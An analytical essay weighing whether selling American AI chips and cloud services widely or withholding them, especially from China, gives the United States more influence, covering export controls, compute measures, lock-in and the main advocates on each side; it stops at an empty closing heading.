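# Selling American AI technology widely or withholding it: which gives the United States more influence over global AI?

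## What the United States sells and what it can withhold

American companies design most of the best specialised chips that artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on, own much of the world's cloud capacity, and develop many of the leading AI models. The US government influences who abroad may have this technology mainly through export controls, which require a licence before a product or technology goes to certain countries, buyers or uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls. Since October 2022, BIS has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, though the limits on what China may buy have changed several times.

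Two camps disagree about how to use this position. One wants to sell American AI technology as widely as possible, so that other countries come to depend on it and Chinese suppliers have fewer customers. The other wants to withhold the best of it, above all from China, because it thinks a lead in computing power is worth more than the market. Official policy combines both approaches. In a November 2026 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a new restriction and also committed the country to "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

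### The AI stack

The industry calls the layers beneath an AI service the AI stack. Chips are the bottom layer. Training a model means adjusting billions of numerical parameters against a large body of data, and running the finished model (inference) means putting new inputs through those parameters. Both mainly involve multiplying large tables of numbers, which a graphics processing unit, or GPU, does in parallel. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are by far the most widely used chips for this work. It compares each year's fastest chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and finds that the two rivals had narrowed the gap, but not by enough to threaten Nvidia's dominance. That contest hardly matters to Washington, since all three companies are American. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's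 Ascend series.

The next layer above chips is data centres and the clouds that rent them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest clouds. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that American or Chinese operators dominate AI infrastructure generally. Most other governments therefore have to rent from one side or the other. Renting also lets a company use chips in another country over a network without taking delivery of them.

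The software layer includes CUDA, the framework programmers use to write code for Nvidia chips, and the libraries Nvidia has built on it. A company that has written its code and trained its engineers around CUDA has difficulty switching to Huawei's chips, or even AMD's. Economists call this lock-in, and much of the case for selling widely depends on it.

Models form a higher layer, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models but don't release the parameters. Other developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are strong competitors in these. Applications, the products people use, form the top layer, which is the most fragmented.

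American companies can also export the whole stack as a bundle. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package in which the software company Salesforce offers AI agents that run on its own cloud architecture and use both its own models and other companies'.

### Why control starts with chips

Advanced AI chips have to be manufactured, shipped and installed, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia, AMD and Google design these chips but do not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this memory. The factories depend on a few toolmakers. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet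 lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and American and Japanese companies supply most of the other critical equipment.

Much of this chain lies outside the United States. Washington reaches it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American licensing to goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology or software. A chip leaving Taiwan can therefore need a licence from BIS. The controls thus also depend on allied governments and companies that have their own customers to lose. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis and a critic of the controls, writes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the rules have dragged Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea into a contest between two other countries.

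The United States has less control over the upper layers, models and cloud services. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The Biden administration tried in January 2025 to require licences for the weights of some closed models, but the Commerce Department never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the category for model weights from its control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the change. Cloud services are easier to switch off than models, but the government still regulates access to them through the hardware. Its new rule on remote access covers the movement of chips, requiring a licence when the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre serving large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies.

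Still, chips are not decisive. Chatham House argues that the "chokepoint" view of hardware is out of date because developers can also improve models through better algorithms. It cites DeepSeek, which released a high-performing model far more cheaply than its American competitors, but it accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. The disagreement is therefore more about how much a chip shortage hinders a capable developer than about whether the United States can cause one.

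### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the computing power available for AI. Counting chips gives a poor measure of it, because one chip may do fifteen times the work of another. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents: one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. The simplest conversion divides a chip's arithmetic speed by the H100's. Nvidia's published specifications give roughly these figures, with speed in trillions of operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

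| Nvidia chip | Arithmetic speed | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (a reduced version for China) | 148 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 1 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 989 | 1 | 4.8 |
| B300 (Blackwell series) | about 2,250 | about 2.3 | 8 |

The conversion matters for reading any official announcement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out a deal, agreed on 23 November 2026, to authorise up to 300,000 "advanced chips" for Qatar through 2028, but does not name a model. The full 300,000 would equal 300,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H200s, or close to 700,000 if they were all B300s.

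BIS measures computing power with its own metric, total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800. The remote-access rule applies above 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s, which is a small cluster by the standards of companies that train leading models.

H100-equivalents are a rough measure because they depend on which arithmetic the analyst counts. The newest chips gain most on 4-bit numbers, and counting those makes a B300 closer to three and a half H100s than to two. The measure also leaves out memory. The H20 scores low in the third column of the table, but it moves data faster than an H100, and the speed of moving data often limits inference. Triolo recounts that Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits and that US officials later came to see it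 as ideal for inference.

Any fixed limit also becomes outdated as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, the world's best chip when officials set a limit would have about a quarter of the leading chip's speed three years later. Del Sozzo and colleagues also estimated that the recent loosening of the controls could reduce the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That is a reduction by a factor of about 6.7, which matches the ratio of the H200's arithmetic speed to the H20's.

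### How a licence works

An exporter has to work out whether the product, destination, buyer or intended use triggers a licence requirement. If any of them does, the company applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and then approves the sale, approves it with conditions or refuses it. Reselling an exported chip to another country can require a new licence, and under the November 2026 rule, so can switching it to a restricted use in the country where it already is.

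Whether a chip export needs a licence can depend on the buyer's nationality as well as its location. The same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau regards these countries as carrying a higher risk of diversion, in which legally exported chips are moved to a buyer or country barred from receiving them. But the rule exempts chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American parent, provided the exporter meets reporting requirements.

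When an export does need a licence, BIS sets the policy for reviewing the application, and much of the argument over China has been about which policy to use. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse by default unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, and most companies treat this as a ban. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits, usually against published criteria about the buyer, the use and the security arrangements, and they can attach conditions to an approval.

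BIS can restrict chip sales quickly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia, AMD and Intel by letter that chips it had previously let them sell to China now needed licences, with a presumption of denial. Loosening controls takes longer to affect sales. BIS put the H200 under case-by-case review in January 2026, but according to Triolo, the conditions attached meant that it had approved no exports by late February. Companies still need approval under a more permissive review policy, so the policy alone is a poor guide to how many chips they will export.

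### Influence over whom, and over what

Leverage here means the ability to change another party's behaviour by offering something it needs or threatening to withdraw it. A supplier's leverage depends on the buyer's outside option, the best alternative available if the supplier cuts it off. Because outside options differ from buyer to buyer, "influence over global AI" is too broad to debate without specifying whose behaviour the United States wants to change.

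China is the hardest case because it has its own chip designers, a government determined to replace imports, and exports it can withhold. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements and magnets, which American weapons makers need. Triolo describes the result as a two-way leverage contest. Allies such as Japan and the Netherlands buy American AI services and also provide parts of the chip supply chain, so Washington needs their cooperation as much as they need its products. A third group, including the Gulf states, Brazil and much of Southeast Asia, could plausibly build on either American or Chinese technology. An approach that works on one of these groups may fail on another, so the United States could consistently sell freely to the Gulf while refusing to sell to China.

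Influence over global AI can also mean influence over different things. One is who builds frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, which depends heavily on who has compute. Another is whose rules apply, whether through the security terms in a sale or the technical standards that others adopt. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* gives this as its reason for exporting, on the theory that whoever builds the largest ecosystem will set global standards. A third is who can be cut off, which depends heavily on the form of the sale. A cloud provider can close an account in an afternoon, but a chip in a foreign customer's own building keeps working for years, and a cut-off affects the customer only when it needs support, spare parts or the next generation. The Qatar deal gives the United States both kinds of hold: up to 200,000 of the chips are for data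 centres that American companies operate, and up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company.

Keeping leverage over Chinese developers can conflict with slowing their progress. Selling H200s to a Chinese developer may keep its engineers on Nvidia's CUDA software, which would let the United States threaten to cut off supply later, but the chips may also help the developer train a better model now. Anyone who claims that selling or withholding gives the United States more influence has to say how much of one aim they would give up for the other.

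### Policy from October 2022 to November 2026

Some recent American documents use "super intelligence" (SI) to mean artificial intelligence. President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the older term with the new one in the executive branch (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order defines SI as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so an "SI semiconductor" in a BIS rule is an AI chip. The term does not carry the older meaning of "superintelligence", a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the websites of several departments.

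The main events are these:

- **October 2022:** BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and tightens the rules in October 2023 and December 2024.
- **January 2025:** The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered licensing system for AI chips covering the whole world.
- **April 2025:** The Trump administration stops sales of the H20 to China by requiring licences with a presumption of denial.
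- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **July 2025:** The administration reverses course on the H20 and says that it will grant licences.
- **23 July 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14320, which promotes exports of the full American AI stack.
- **January 2026:** BIS moves the H200 to case-by-case review for China, and the administration puts a 25 per cent tariff on the chip.
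- **16 November 2026:** The Commerce Department names 33 consortia whose export packages will get government backing and faster licence reviews.
- **19 November 2026:** The remote-access rule takes effect, adds licence requirements for five countries and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **23 November 2026:** The Commerce Department announces the Qatar deal.

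## The argument for selling widely

Supporters of wide sales mostly make their case in interviews, posts and statements to Congress, a piece at a time. Put together, it has five steps:

1. A customer who cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones, so each American sale takes business from a Chinese company.
2. A customer who has built on American chips and software finds it expensive to leave.
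3. Customers with American chips will tend to use American clouds, models and applications as well.
4. Countries that depend on American technology will adopt American standards and accept American conditions.
5. Foreign revenue pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead.

Each step is an assumption about how buyers or companies behave, and it's possible to accept some of them and reject others.

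### Who makes the case

The best-known advocate of selling widely is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the nation "is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He added that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. He had argued the point at much greater length in April 2026 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who took the other side. In that conversation, Huang described AI as a "five-layer cake", with energy at the bottom and applications at the top, and said the United States had to win every layer.

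In the White House, the main advocates have been David Sacks, a venture capitalist who joined the administration in 2025 as its lead adviser on AI, and Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser. Both stress taking customers from Huawei. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* reports that Krishnan said in September 2025 that the race was about getting most of the world to use the American stack and that "the metric is market share". He suggested measuring share by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Axios called this aspirational because Chinese usage is hard to measure.

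The fullest written version of this argument is *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. It covers lock-in, standards and the spread from chips to other layers of AI technology. It also quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department licenses the exports, on a planned data-centre campus in the United Arab Emirates. Lutnick said the agreement contained "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion", implying that a seller can obtain conditions from a buyer.

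Nvidia would profit from the policy Huang recommends. In 2025 he complained on an earnings call that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, warns in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang is "doubtless talking his agenda and book". That is a good reason to check Huang's numbers. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped in its record year, Huang answered "Millions", but AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) gives an estimate of 805,000 Ascend AI chips for 2025. Still, a financial interest doesn't make Huang's reasoning wrong, and the Internet Governance Project, an academic group, agrees with him while acknowledging that his view suits his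 company.

### Selling to third countries and selling to China

"Selling widely" can mean selling the best chips to allies and undecided countries, or selling older chips to China. Huang supports both, and people often defend them together, but they carry different risks. A Blackwell chip in Japan or Qatar adds to a partner's computing power, and the main danger is that a Chinese company obtains or rents it. An H200 sold to a buyer in Shenzhen adds one H100-equivalent to China's computing power, unless it replaces a chip the buyer would have had anyway.

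The America First Policy Institute supports selling American AI technology only to countries other than China. It wants more government finance and simpler licensing for those exports, but would keep high-end chips from China. It would also ban sales to China of the immersion lithography machines that Chinese factories used to make their first 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre AI chips. These positions are consistent, since a weaker Chinese chip industry has less to offer other countries.

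Sacks started from a similar position. In a June 2025 interview covered in Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*, he said, "The leading American semiconductor should not go to China." He was worried then about sales to other countries. If Washington restricted those too tightly, he said, Americans would one day find Huawei everywhere and ask, "Why didn't we take advantage of that and lock it in?" Later that month he put Nvidia one and a half to two years ahead of Huawei and said "we don't want China to catch up", according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*.

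In July the administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China. Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said it was important to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). "You just don't want to hand Huawei the entire Chinese market," he said in an interview quoted by Wccftech. In September, after Beijing had told companies to stop buying certain Nvidia processors, he wrote that "China is not desperate for our chips" (post reproduced by Webull) and took this as a reason to sell more freely abroad. By December he was defending sales of the H200, which he called a "lagging" technology (Bloomberg, republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

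Sacks could say that he had kept to his June principle, because Washington still barred the Blackwell chips, but the chips it would sell no longer had to be as far behind. In December he defended selling China the H200, which was nearly seven times faster than the chip he had defended in July. The administration justified the sale partly by the H200's 18-month lag behind Nvidia's latest chips. It also judged that Huawei could already offer comparable power by linking hundreds of weaker processors, reasoning that would support selling China a better Nvidia chip each time Huawei improves.

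Krishnan's emphasis shifted too. When he discussed the April 2025 restrictions on the H20, he spoke of "bipartisan and broad concern" about what could happen to chips inside China, according to AI Frontiers. By September he was defending sales of older chips there as a way to cut Huawei's revenue.

The administration now seems satisfied with its current restrictions. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, though Huang told House members on 1 December that banning all sales would push China to build its own industry.

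### Whether American sales replace Chinese ones

Displacement is the share of American chip sales that replaces rival chips the buyer would otherwise have obtained. Suppose Nvidia sells 100,000 H200s in China, which is about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If displacement is 80 per cent, Chinese chipmakers lose orders for 80,000 H100-equivalents and China's total compute rises by 20,000. If it is 20 per cent, they lose orders for 20,000 and China's total compute rises by 80,000. Higher displacement therefore makes a sale to China more useful to the United States and less dangerous.

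Huang argues as if displacement were nearly complete. "It's a chip that they can make themselves," he told Patel. Patel replied that Huawei's Ascend 910C has only a third to a half of the H200's performance, and that by some estimates China has a tenth of America's computing power. Huang said that Chinese companies use twice as many chips, and that they can do so because they have abundant energy and empty, fully powered data centres.

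This reply creates a problem for Huang's argument. If power and buildings are idle for lack of chips, a Chinese company can install every chip Huawei makes and then install Nvidia's as well. Patel also asked him how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to win the Chinese market if Chinese companies would do just as well without them. Huang answered that without a better choice, "you'll take the only choice you have". That explains why Huawei's sales go up when Nvidia leaves, but it doesn't show that Huawei can make enough chips to fill the gap.

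Krishnan's argument depends less on displacing Huawei than Huang's does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had objected that even older American chips would help Chinese developers improve their models. Krishnan replied that the sales would deprive Huawei of revenue and so slow its technical progress. This works only if Huawei has to compete openly for its revenue, and Beijing can prevent that. Pottinger (2026), who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Beijing had set aside nearly $70 billion in December 2025 to subsidise the semiconductor industry. Also in December 2025, Sacks said that the H200 decision had been partly meant to take market share from Huawei, but conceded that the Chinese government had "figured that out" and was keeping the chips out.

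Huang responds to this kind of pessimism by saying, "If we lose it, we lose it. But why do we concede it?" If Beijing refuses every chip, the United States loses little by offering them. But Beijing controls its imports, so it can also admit Nvidia's chips only where Huawei has nothing to sell. Those sales wouldn't displace any of Huawei's, and all of the chips' computing power would add to China's total.

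Outside China, Huawei can displace American chips only if it has chips to export. Sacks wrote on X in 2025 that China was already sending Huawei chips and DeepSeek models to the Global South. AI Frontiers disputed this in December 2025, saying Huawei was exporting no AI chips and was unlikely to start before it had met demand at home. Five months later, Huang said Huawei had started exporting them, as reported in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

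Selling to China also conflicts with selling to other countries. As long as Huawei's factories limit its output, any Huawei chip that Nvidia displaces in China becomes available for export, possibly to the countries Sacks wants to lock in. Advocates of selling to China can answer that factory capacity isn't fixed, and that Huawei will build less of it if it has less revenue. That may well be right over several years, but in the meantime, selling to China could make Huawei a stronger competitor abroad.

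### How long lock-in lasts

Huang bases his case for lock-in on developers. He says half of the world's AI developers are in China, and if they write for CUDA, their work makes Nvidia's chips more useful to everyone. He compares CUDA with x86 and ARM, the processor designs that most personal computers and phones use, which have kept their positions for decades because so much software depends on them. The America First Policy Institute adds that PyTorch, the most popular programming library for machine learning, runs on top of CUDA, so even developers who use free software end up relying on Nvidia.

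Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years without locking anyone in, and that Chinese companies now make very successful electric cars and phones of their own. Huang replied, "We are not a car," arguing that programmers can't switch as easily as drivers can change car brands. Patel's better example was Anthropic, which runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Huang did not deny this, but said moving a model takes a lot of work.

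Both are partly right, because buyers differ in how easily they can switch chips. A leading AI company has specialists who can adapt its software to a new chip. A ministry or hospital group that downloads a model wants it to work straight away, and will probably buy whatever hardware it runs best on. Lock-in should therefore be strongest among smaller customers in third countries and weakest among the large Chinese developers, which have the engineers to switch and a government urging them to do so.

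Huang's own account of China suggests the same. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that Nvidia went "from 95% market share to 0%" there, and he told Patel that the American controls had made China's AI developers concentrate on domestic chip designs. He blames Washington, but if three years of American pressure could turn developers away from CUDA, Chinese pressure could too, even with Nvidia still selling. Lock-in might still be worth having for a few years, since Huawei's software would improve more slowly with fewer people using it, but that is a smaller benefit than the decades of lock-in seen with x86.

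### From chips to clouds and models

The White House wants chip sales to lead to sales of everything built on them. Some of its officials have Huawei's success with 5G networks in mind. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said that countries bought from Huawei because the United States had not put together an alternative package.

AI Frontiers argues that the comparison with Huawei's 5G equipment fails, because buyers of that equipment have to use Huawei's 5G software, while an AI chip will run anyone's model. Of 103 models that Chinese developers produced in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware. Selling more chips abroad could even help Chinese models. Many companies and governments prefer open-weight models, which are more private and easier to customise, and most of the best ones were Chinese when the article was written. Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken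 Meta's Llama that September as the most popular open-weight family. The United States could therefore lead in chip sales and still lose the market for the models that run on them.

Dean Ball, the main author of the executive order on exporting the American stack, has written that Washington could end up subsidising foreign data centres that then run Chinese models. He proposes that American model developers build and run services abroad with hardware companies, as OpenAI does in its OpenAI for Countries programme. The America First Policy Institute would go further and let the government require the data centres it supports to run American models. Features in Nvidia's chips can give an auditor cryptographic proof of which model is running, without revealing what the customer is doing with it.

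Such conditions would create a real link between chips and models, but a package that forbids running Qwen is less attractive to buyers who want to use it. A Chinese supplier can offer them one without that restriction. At the end of 2025, AI Frontiers found that most deals were still plain hardware sales, often with no public conditions. The consortia that the Commerce Department named in November 2026 are an attempt to sell more complete packages.

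Huang makes a different claim, which this objection mostly doesn't address. He thinks the models people use influence which chips they want. If DeepSeek optimised an open-weight model for Huawei's hardware first, he told Patel, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation", because users in the Middle East and the Global South would then want the chips it ran best on. So he would rather have Chinese developers working on Nvidia's chips, even if they produce rivals to American models.

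But market share looks like a poor measure of who is winning. Patel asked Huang what good it would do if a Chinese company were first to build a model that could find the security holes in American software, and ran it on Nvidia hardware. "It's not good," Huang said, though Nvidia's share would be perfect in that case. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, said at the December hearing that the race "is not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

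### Turning dependence into influence

A dominant supplier can influence its customers without threatening them. The America First Policy Institute's main example is mobile telephony, where the European standard, GSM, competed with an American one, CDMA. CDMA was technically better, but more companies came to rely on GSM, which had over 90 per cent of the market by 2014. The institute expects CUDA and other American standards to spread in the same way. The example has limits, though, because Europe's handset makers lost the smartphone market to American and Asian companies despite GSM's success.

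Selling also lets Washington set conditions. The institute proposes that exporters use technology that verifies where chips are, and that data-centre operators check the identity of large customers and refuse to sell capacity to China. Washington could ask for this before anything ships, when the buyer has most reason to agree.

Threatening to cut off supply is harder to reconcile with the case for selling. Political scientists call this use of other countries' dependence "weaponised interdependence". The Internet Governance Project sides with Huang but warns that such threats give other countries a reason to look for another supplier. The America First Policy Institute likewise says that the export programme relies on partners believing the American stack is reliable. A seller that promises reliability can't make much use of threats. That may be acceptable with Brazil or Qatar, where Washington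 mainly wants security terms and common standards, but it is a serious limitation with China, where advocates of continued sales often value dependence because Washington might need to exploit it.

China can also threaten in return. In September 2025 Washington extended its controls to the foreign subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Ten days later, according to the institute, Beijing threatened to claim control over products worldwide that contained Chinese rare earths, and Washington suspended its rule for a year.

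AI Frontiers argues that the United States can gain influence by renting out access to AI chips. If the chips stay in data centres in the United States or closely allied countries, American providers can vet users, watch for prohibited work and close accounts. They also earn a continuing income from each chip. AI Frontiers accepts that some governments don't want to depend on data centres abroad, and for them it favours local data centres that an American company helps to build and run.

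### Whether foreign revenue keeps America ahead

Ron Wright, co-founder of an AI industry coalition, argues in the Washington Examiner's *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) that companies use global sales to pay for research and the next generation of manufacturing, so losing a large market weakens American innovation. The America First Policy Institute reports that American chip companies make about three-quarters of their sales abroad and hold half of the world market, while the United States accounts for less than a fifth of demand. The Internet Governance Project cites Federal Reserve economists who found that American suppliers lost far more market value from earlier export controls than the Chinese targets did.

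Those figures cover all kinds of semiconductors, but AI chips have been in short supply. AI Frontiers notes that American AI companies have had to compete with foreign buyers for these chips. If an American customer would have bought the same chip at the same price, selling it abroad brings in no extra money for research and leaves an American developer with less compute.

The Chinese market is also small compared with American spending. Huang valued it at $50 billion for 2025, and Bloomberg's analysts put possible H200 sales there at $10 billion a year. The five largest American builders of AI infrastructure have committed $660 billion to $690 billion for 2026, according to the America First Policy Institute. Only part of that goes to chips, but the amount makes it hard to believe that Nvidia's research depends on China. Revenue is a better argument for selling to the rest of the world,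 and for selling after the shortage ends, when a customer who turned to Huawei might not come back.

The administration has not followed the argument consistently. It requires Nvidia to hand over a share of its revenue from sales to China, which, as Axios points out, takes cash from the companies that are supposed to be outspending their rivals. It has also resisted the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve domestic customers before selling scarce advanced chips abroad. Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) describes how Sacks urged senators to drop the provision. Huang told the Senate he believes in something close to this rule. He told Patel that Nvidia already gives American labs the first chance to buy its newest chips, though he also said that it fills orders "first in, first out" once customers have placed them and have data centres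 ready.

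## The argument for withholding

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech that set the direction of American export controls. Until then, he said, Washington had used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. He thought this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, because so many other technologies depend on them. He wanted "as large of a lead as possible". BIS announced its first broad controls on AI chips three weeks later.

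The two aims produce very different gaps. At the pace of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, an 18-month-old chip has about half the speed of the newest one, so an 18-month sliding scale would always keep China about that far behind. If Washington instead fixes the ceiling at today's best chip, the gap keeps growing, and after six years the newest chip will be about eighteen times as fast as the ceiling. The Trump administration defended the H200 sales by citing an 18-month lag, which amounts to a return to the sliding scale.

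People who want to withhold chips mostly share Sullivan's aim, and their case rests on five assumptions. The first is that compute largely decides who leads in AI. The second is that Chinese chipmakers already sell all they can make, so American chips add to China's compute. The third is that Washington can enforce its controls, and the fourth is that the allies that make chipmaking tools and memory will go along with them. The fifth is that the United States can use its lead before China closes it. If compute matters little, the other four assumptions hardly matter. If one of those four is only partly true, withholding chips still has an effect, but a smaller one.

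### Advocates and their interests

David Feith, a senior fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute, set out most of the case in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), his June 2026 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. He called compute China's "principal chokepoint in the AI race". His claim that Chinese chips are weak relied partly on Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who argued in December 2025 that Huawei can't catch Nvidia. Matt Pottinger told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that selling H200s would speed up China's military modernisation. Dario Amodei compared such sales that month to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang calls such comparisons "lousy".

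Secretary of State Marco Rubio belongs to the administration that approved the H200 sales, but he supports tighter controls on chipmaking tools. "That lead is not irreversible, it has to be sustained," he told senators in June, according to ABC News.

The Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December showed how far the two parties agree. In Hendrix's transcript, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, says that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American in either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) describes how two Republicans, Katie Britt and Pete Ricketts, also challenged Huang's judgement and credibility. The agreement is mostly limited to China. Warren wants to rein in AI development at home, while Feith wants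 light regulation there.

Some advocates of withholding would profit from it. Keeping chips from Chinese developers slows Anthropic's rivals, many of which give strong models away, and leaves more chips for American buyers during a shortage. Other American AI companies with closed models would benefit in the same way. Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, has been a driving force behind a bill to restrict chipmaking tools, according to a Reuters article that the Internet Governance Project cites. Chinese memory makers need such tools to compete with Micron.

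Public opinion favours the harder line in Congress, which the Internet Governance Project blames on special-interest lobbying. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute in which 57 per cent supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 per cent opposed them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, put support at "over 60 per cent", which is closer to the 64 per cent who said, in answer to a broader question, that chip trade policy should prioritise stopping China from gaining a military advantage in AI.

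### Whether compute decides who leads

Feith lists talent, capital, energy, data and compute as the factors that will settle the competition. He grants that China is strong in many of them, but argues that compute will probably be decisive because frontier AI rewards scale. A developer with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. He points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described the shortage of advanced chips as their major constraint. That is fairly good evidence, since companies don't usually advertise a weakness, though executives may also be using the shortage as an excuse.

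The Internet Governance Project rejects the idea that AI is a race with a finish line. It relies on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain wealth and power more by using a new technology throughout the economy than by inventing it first. If Ding is right, a small American lead in the best models is worth less than the hawks think. But using AI throughout an economy also takes chips, because every query runs on them. A shortage would therefore slow AI's spread, and the chips worth withholding would include those best suited to inference, like the H20.

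A more direct challenge is Chatham House's point that better algorithms can make up for missing hardware. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei answered this kind of argument by saying that companies use the savings from more efficient training to train better models. A method that halves training costs helps a company with a million chips as much as one with a hundred thousand, provided both have the method. DeepSeek publishes much of its research, so American companies can use it. But a developer with fewer chips can stay close behind if copying costs less than inventing. Feith himself complains that Chinese companies copy through distillation, in which a developer sends huge numbers of queries to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Compute may therefore affect who reaches a capability first more than how long others take to follow.

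### Whether American chips add to China's total

Huang thinks a Chinese customer who can't buy an H200 will buy from Huawei, but Feith thinks Huawei has too little to sell. He cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, and he says its latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags behind the H100 of 2022. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, an American sale takes little or no business from it, and nearly all of the computing power in an H200 shipment adds to China's total.

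This account is more accurate for a single year than for a decade. Critics of the controls reply that refusing to sell drives China to build the factories it lacks. According to the Internet Governance Project, Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment had less than 15 per cent of their home market before the American controls, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. They supply about 40 per cent of the machines for etching and for depositing thin films. In December 2025 Beijing also began requiring chip factories that want approval for new capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers.

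Feith answers that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the controls. China became a leading producer of high-speed trains, solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles, ships and drones without facing comparable American restrictions. It also published its Made in China 2025 plan, which covered semiconductors, seven years before BIS restricted AI chips. "Reducing controls would not prevent Chinese indigenization – it would subsidize it," he told the senators.

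His examples show that selling to China doesn't stop Beijing from building up its own industries, which is a serious problem for Huang's argument, but they don't show that controls have no effect on the pace. A Chinese chip factory that could buy the best American machine had little reason to help a domestic toolmaker improve a worse one, whatever Beijing wanted. The controls gave it a reason, and the rise in domestic market share fits that account. But they also took away machines, parts and expertise that would have made the effort easier. China can therefore be trying harder and still producing less than it would have without controls, at least for some years.

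### Why tools matter more than chips

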